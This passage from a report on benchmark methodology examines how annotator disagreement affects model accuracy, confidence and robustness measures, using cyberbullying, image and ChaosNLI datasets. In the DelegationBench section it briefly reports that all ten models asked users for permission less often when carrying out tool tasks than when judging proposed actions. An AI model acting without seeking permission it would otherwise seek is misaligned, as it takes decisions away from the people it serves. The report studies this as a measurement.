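The order of the models changed little. Pochampally reports that the ranking on all 149 scenarios with a majority correlates at 0.96 with the ranking on unanimous scenarios and at 0.94 with the ranking on contested ones. These figures are high partly because the full set contains both groups. The correlation between the two groups themselves, calculated from the scores in the table, is about 0.84. GPT-5.6 Sol falls from sixth to ninth, and Qwen rises from eighth to fifth. With so few scenarios, chance could explain some of this movement.

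#### Grading cyberbullying

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) studies 9,553 Instagram comments that five people had labelled for the severity of cyberbullying. All five chose the same level (mild, moderate or severe) for only 4.1 per cent of comments. The researchers call a comment clear if at least four people chose the same level, and contested otherwise. About three quarters were contested.

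The model's error rate was 1.91 times as high on contested comments as on clear ones, and contested comments accounted for 85 per cent of all errors. Other definitions of "contested" gave ratios of 2.05 and 2.3. Bisharat and colleagues call this association partly mechanical. If three people choose "moderate" and two choose "severe", one changed vote would reverse the majority and turn a correct prediction into an error.

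A different scoring rule reverses the result. The researchers also asked models to predict what share of people chose each level, and measured the error with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual shares. Errors were largest on unanimous comments (0.32 to 0.34) and smallest on those where people split three to two (0.06 to 0.07). For example, a model that predicts a 60–40 split scores 0 when people divide that way, but 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 when they all choose the first level. Claim (a) therefore depends on whether the model is asked for the majority's answer or for how people divide.

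Bisharat and colleagues also tested a practical use of claim (a), deciding which answers a person should check. They supposed that human moderators would check 30 per cent of the comments, and measured the model's accuracy on the rest.

| How to choose the comments for moderators | Accuracy on the remaining comments |
|---|---|
| Most disagreement among the five annotators | 75.0% |
| Lowest confidence of the model | 77.0% |
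| Both combined | 77.2% |

The model's confidence was a better guide than the annotators' disagreement, and combining the two barely helped. When half the comments were sent to moderators, the combined method reached 82.8 per cent, compared with 79.7 per cent for confidence alone. Some of that gain came from removing the comments whose majority labels were least reliable. An evaluator who can see a model's confidence may therefore gain little from collecting five labels per item for this purpose.

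#### Confidence and disagreement

A model's confidence is a poor substitute for annotator agreement, even when it predicts errors well. In the cyberbullying study, the two had a correlation of only about 0.12. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 between vision models' uncertainty and people's disagreement on two image collections, CIFAR-10H (animals and vehicles) and FER+ (facial expressions).

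Agreement between models also differs from agreement between people. On 50.4 per cent of the CIFAR-10H images and 33.5 per cent of the FER+ images, all eight models gave the same label while people disagreed. The CIFAR-10H figure should be read with caution, because about 51 people labelled each image and a single dissenting vote counts as disagreement. People were unanimous on 35.7 per cent of these images, which is almost exactly the share we would expect if every image were clear and each person mislabelled 2 per cent of them at random (0.98⁵¹ = 0.357). The correlations are better evidence because they use the whole spread of votes.

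Neither image collection tests claim (a), because the study compares disagreement with uncertainty rather than accuracy. ChaosNLI, a 2020 dataset, would suit such a test well. It has 100 judgements per item on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With that many judgements, few items would end up in the wrong agreement group by chance.

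*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) tested three small language models on ChaosNLI. Their accuracy was between 53 and 75 per cent on one half of the dataset and between 50 and 53 per cent on the other. These scores cover all the items in each half, so they don't show whether the models did worse on items where annotators disagreed more.

### Whether the drop itself varies

None of these studies tests claim (b), because none measures how far a model's score falls in each agreement group when the source of the material changes. Bisharat and colleagues repeated part of their work on datasets about irony and abusive messages, but they trained a new model on each dataset. Dogah also matched the training material to each half of ChaosNLI. Both choices remove the shift that claim (b) is about.

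ChaosNLI could support a good test if an analyst kept the shift between its two halves, which come from the older datasets SNLI and MNLI. The analyst could train a model on SNLI, test it on both halves and compare the drops across agreement groups, using the methods from the section on comparing drops. Training a second model on MNLI would show whether the MNLI items are simply harder. But ChaosNLI concentrates on ambiguous items, so the highest-agreement group may be small.

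Claim (b) could also be tested on offensive language. Bisharat and colleagues cite *Agreeing to Disagree*, a 2021 dataset by Leonardelli and colleagues that preserves annotators' disagreement about such language. A test with data like these would need messages from at least two sources, with the same instructions and number of annotators for each source.

DelegationBench includes a change of setting, though not of text. In its main test, models judge a proposed action. In a second test, on 48 of the scenarios, they carry out the task with simulated tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked the user for permission in 47.5 per cent of the judgements but only 4.2 per cent of the tool tasks, and all ten models asked less often when acting. Pochampally has released the students' labels and the models' decisions, so an analyst could check whether behaviour changed more on scenarios the students disagreed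 on, although 48 scenarios would give only a rough answer.

The same study shows that a change in the prompt could easily be mistaken for a change in the material. Across five equivalent ways of asking a question, the share of scenarios on which GPT-OSS-20B chose to act changed by up to 52.5 points, while the largest change for Claude Opus 4.8 was 4.2 points. Anyone comparing a general model's results on two kinds of text should use the same prompt for both and repeat the comparison with at least one other prompt.

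### Filtering benchmarks by agreement

Many evaluations remove contested items because the right answer is unclear. Bisharat and colleagues left 1,757 comments (15.5 per cent of the total) out of their accuracy comparison because no severity level had the most votes. Pochampally left out the seven scenarios on which all three students differed.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, kept contested items but scored them differently. They tested language models on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. For each dataset, they drew 1,000 items at random and a separate set of 200 on which between a third and a half of the annotators had disagreed with the majority. On the contested set, they measured how closely models predicted the share of annotators giving each answer. They did not measure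 how often models chose the majority's answer there, because they considered that answer ill-defined.

This also tests whether a language model can identify contested items when there is only one annotator. On the contested set, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers came closer to the human shares than comparable chat models in only 18 per cent of comparisons, compared with 62 per cent on the random set. An evaluator who used a reasoning model to remove contested items could therefore miss many of the items people disagree on most.

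#### What a unanimous test set gains

A unanimous test set has more trustworthy reference answers, and a model's errors on it are less likely to be matters of opinion. Models can also rank in much the same order on it as on the full set, as they do in DelegationBench. But keeping only unanimous items can remove a lot of data. It would leave 79 of the 156 scenarios in DelegationBench and 392 of the 9,553 comments in the cyberbullying study. By the rough estimate from the manual-review counts, it could remove over half of the new Wikipedia and Amazon questions.

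The scores would also rise without any improvement in the models. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the majority on 58.1 per cent of all scenarios with a majority answer, but on 72.7 per cent of the unanimous ones. Someone who read only the second figure would underestimate how often the model might disagree with a typical user about what it should do.

#### What the filter hides about robustness

Filtering changes the measured drop as well as the scores. In the invented example from the section on comparing drops, the score would fall by 10 points on a filtered benchmark, compared with 14.1 points across all questions. But errors would triple on the filtered benchmark, while across all questions they multiply by 2.25. Filtering therefore makes the model look more robust if the drop is measured in points, but less robust if it is measured by the relative increase in errors.

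Keeping only the questions that annotators answered unanimously can also remove part of the shift. This filter would delete at least six of the ten yes-or-no questions in the opening rows of the Amazon set, but someone who uses a model to read reviews would want to know how the model handles such questions.

The questions that pass the filter may also be clearer in one test set than in the other, so the false drops described in the section on having few annotators could still occur.

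Removing bad questions doesn't necessarily make a drop smaller. In the SQuAD study, Miller and colleagues checked questions by hand, removing only the faulty ones and keeping contested ones that were sound. This raised the models' average F1 by 0.86 points on the new Wikipedia test set but hardly changed it on the Amazon set, so the gap between the two sets grew by almost a point. The models' ranking stayed the same.

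An evaluator can get the benefits of a unanimous test set without deleting the other questions by reporting a score for each agreement group beside the overall score. Pochampally does this for DelegationBench, using all 149 scenarios with a majority answer as the main result. A robustness study should report each group's score and question count on both the original and shifted sets, so that readers can calculate the drops and see how many questions a filter would have removed.
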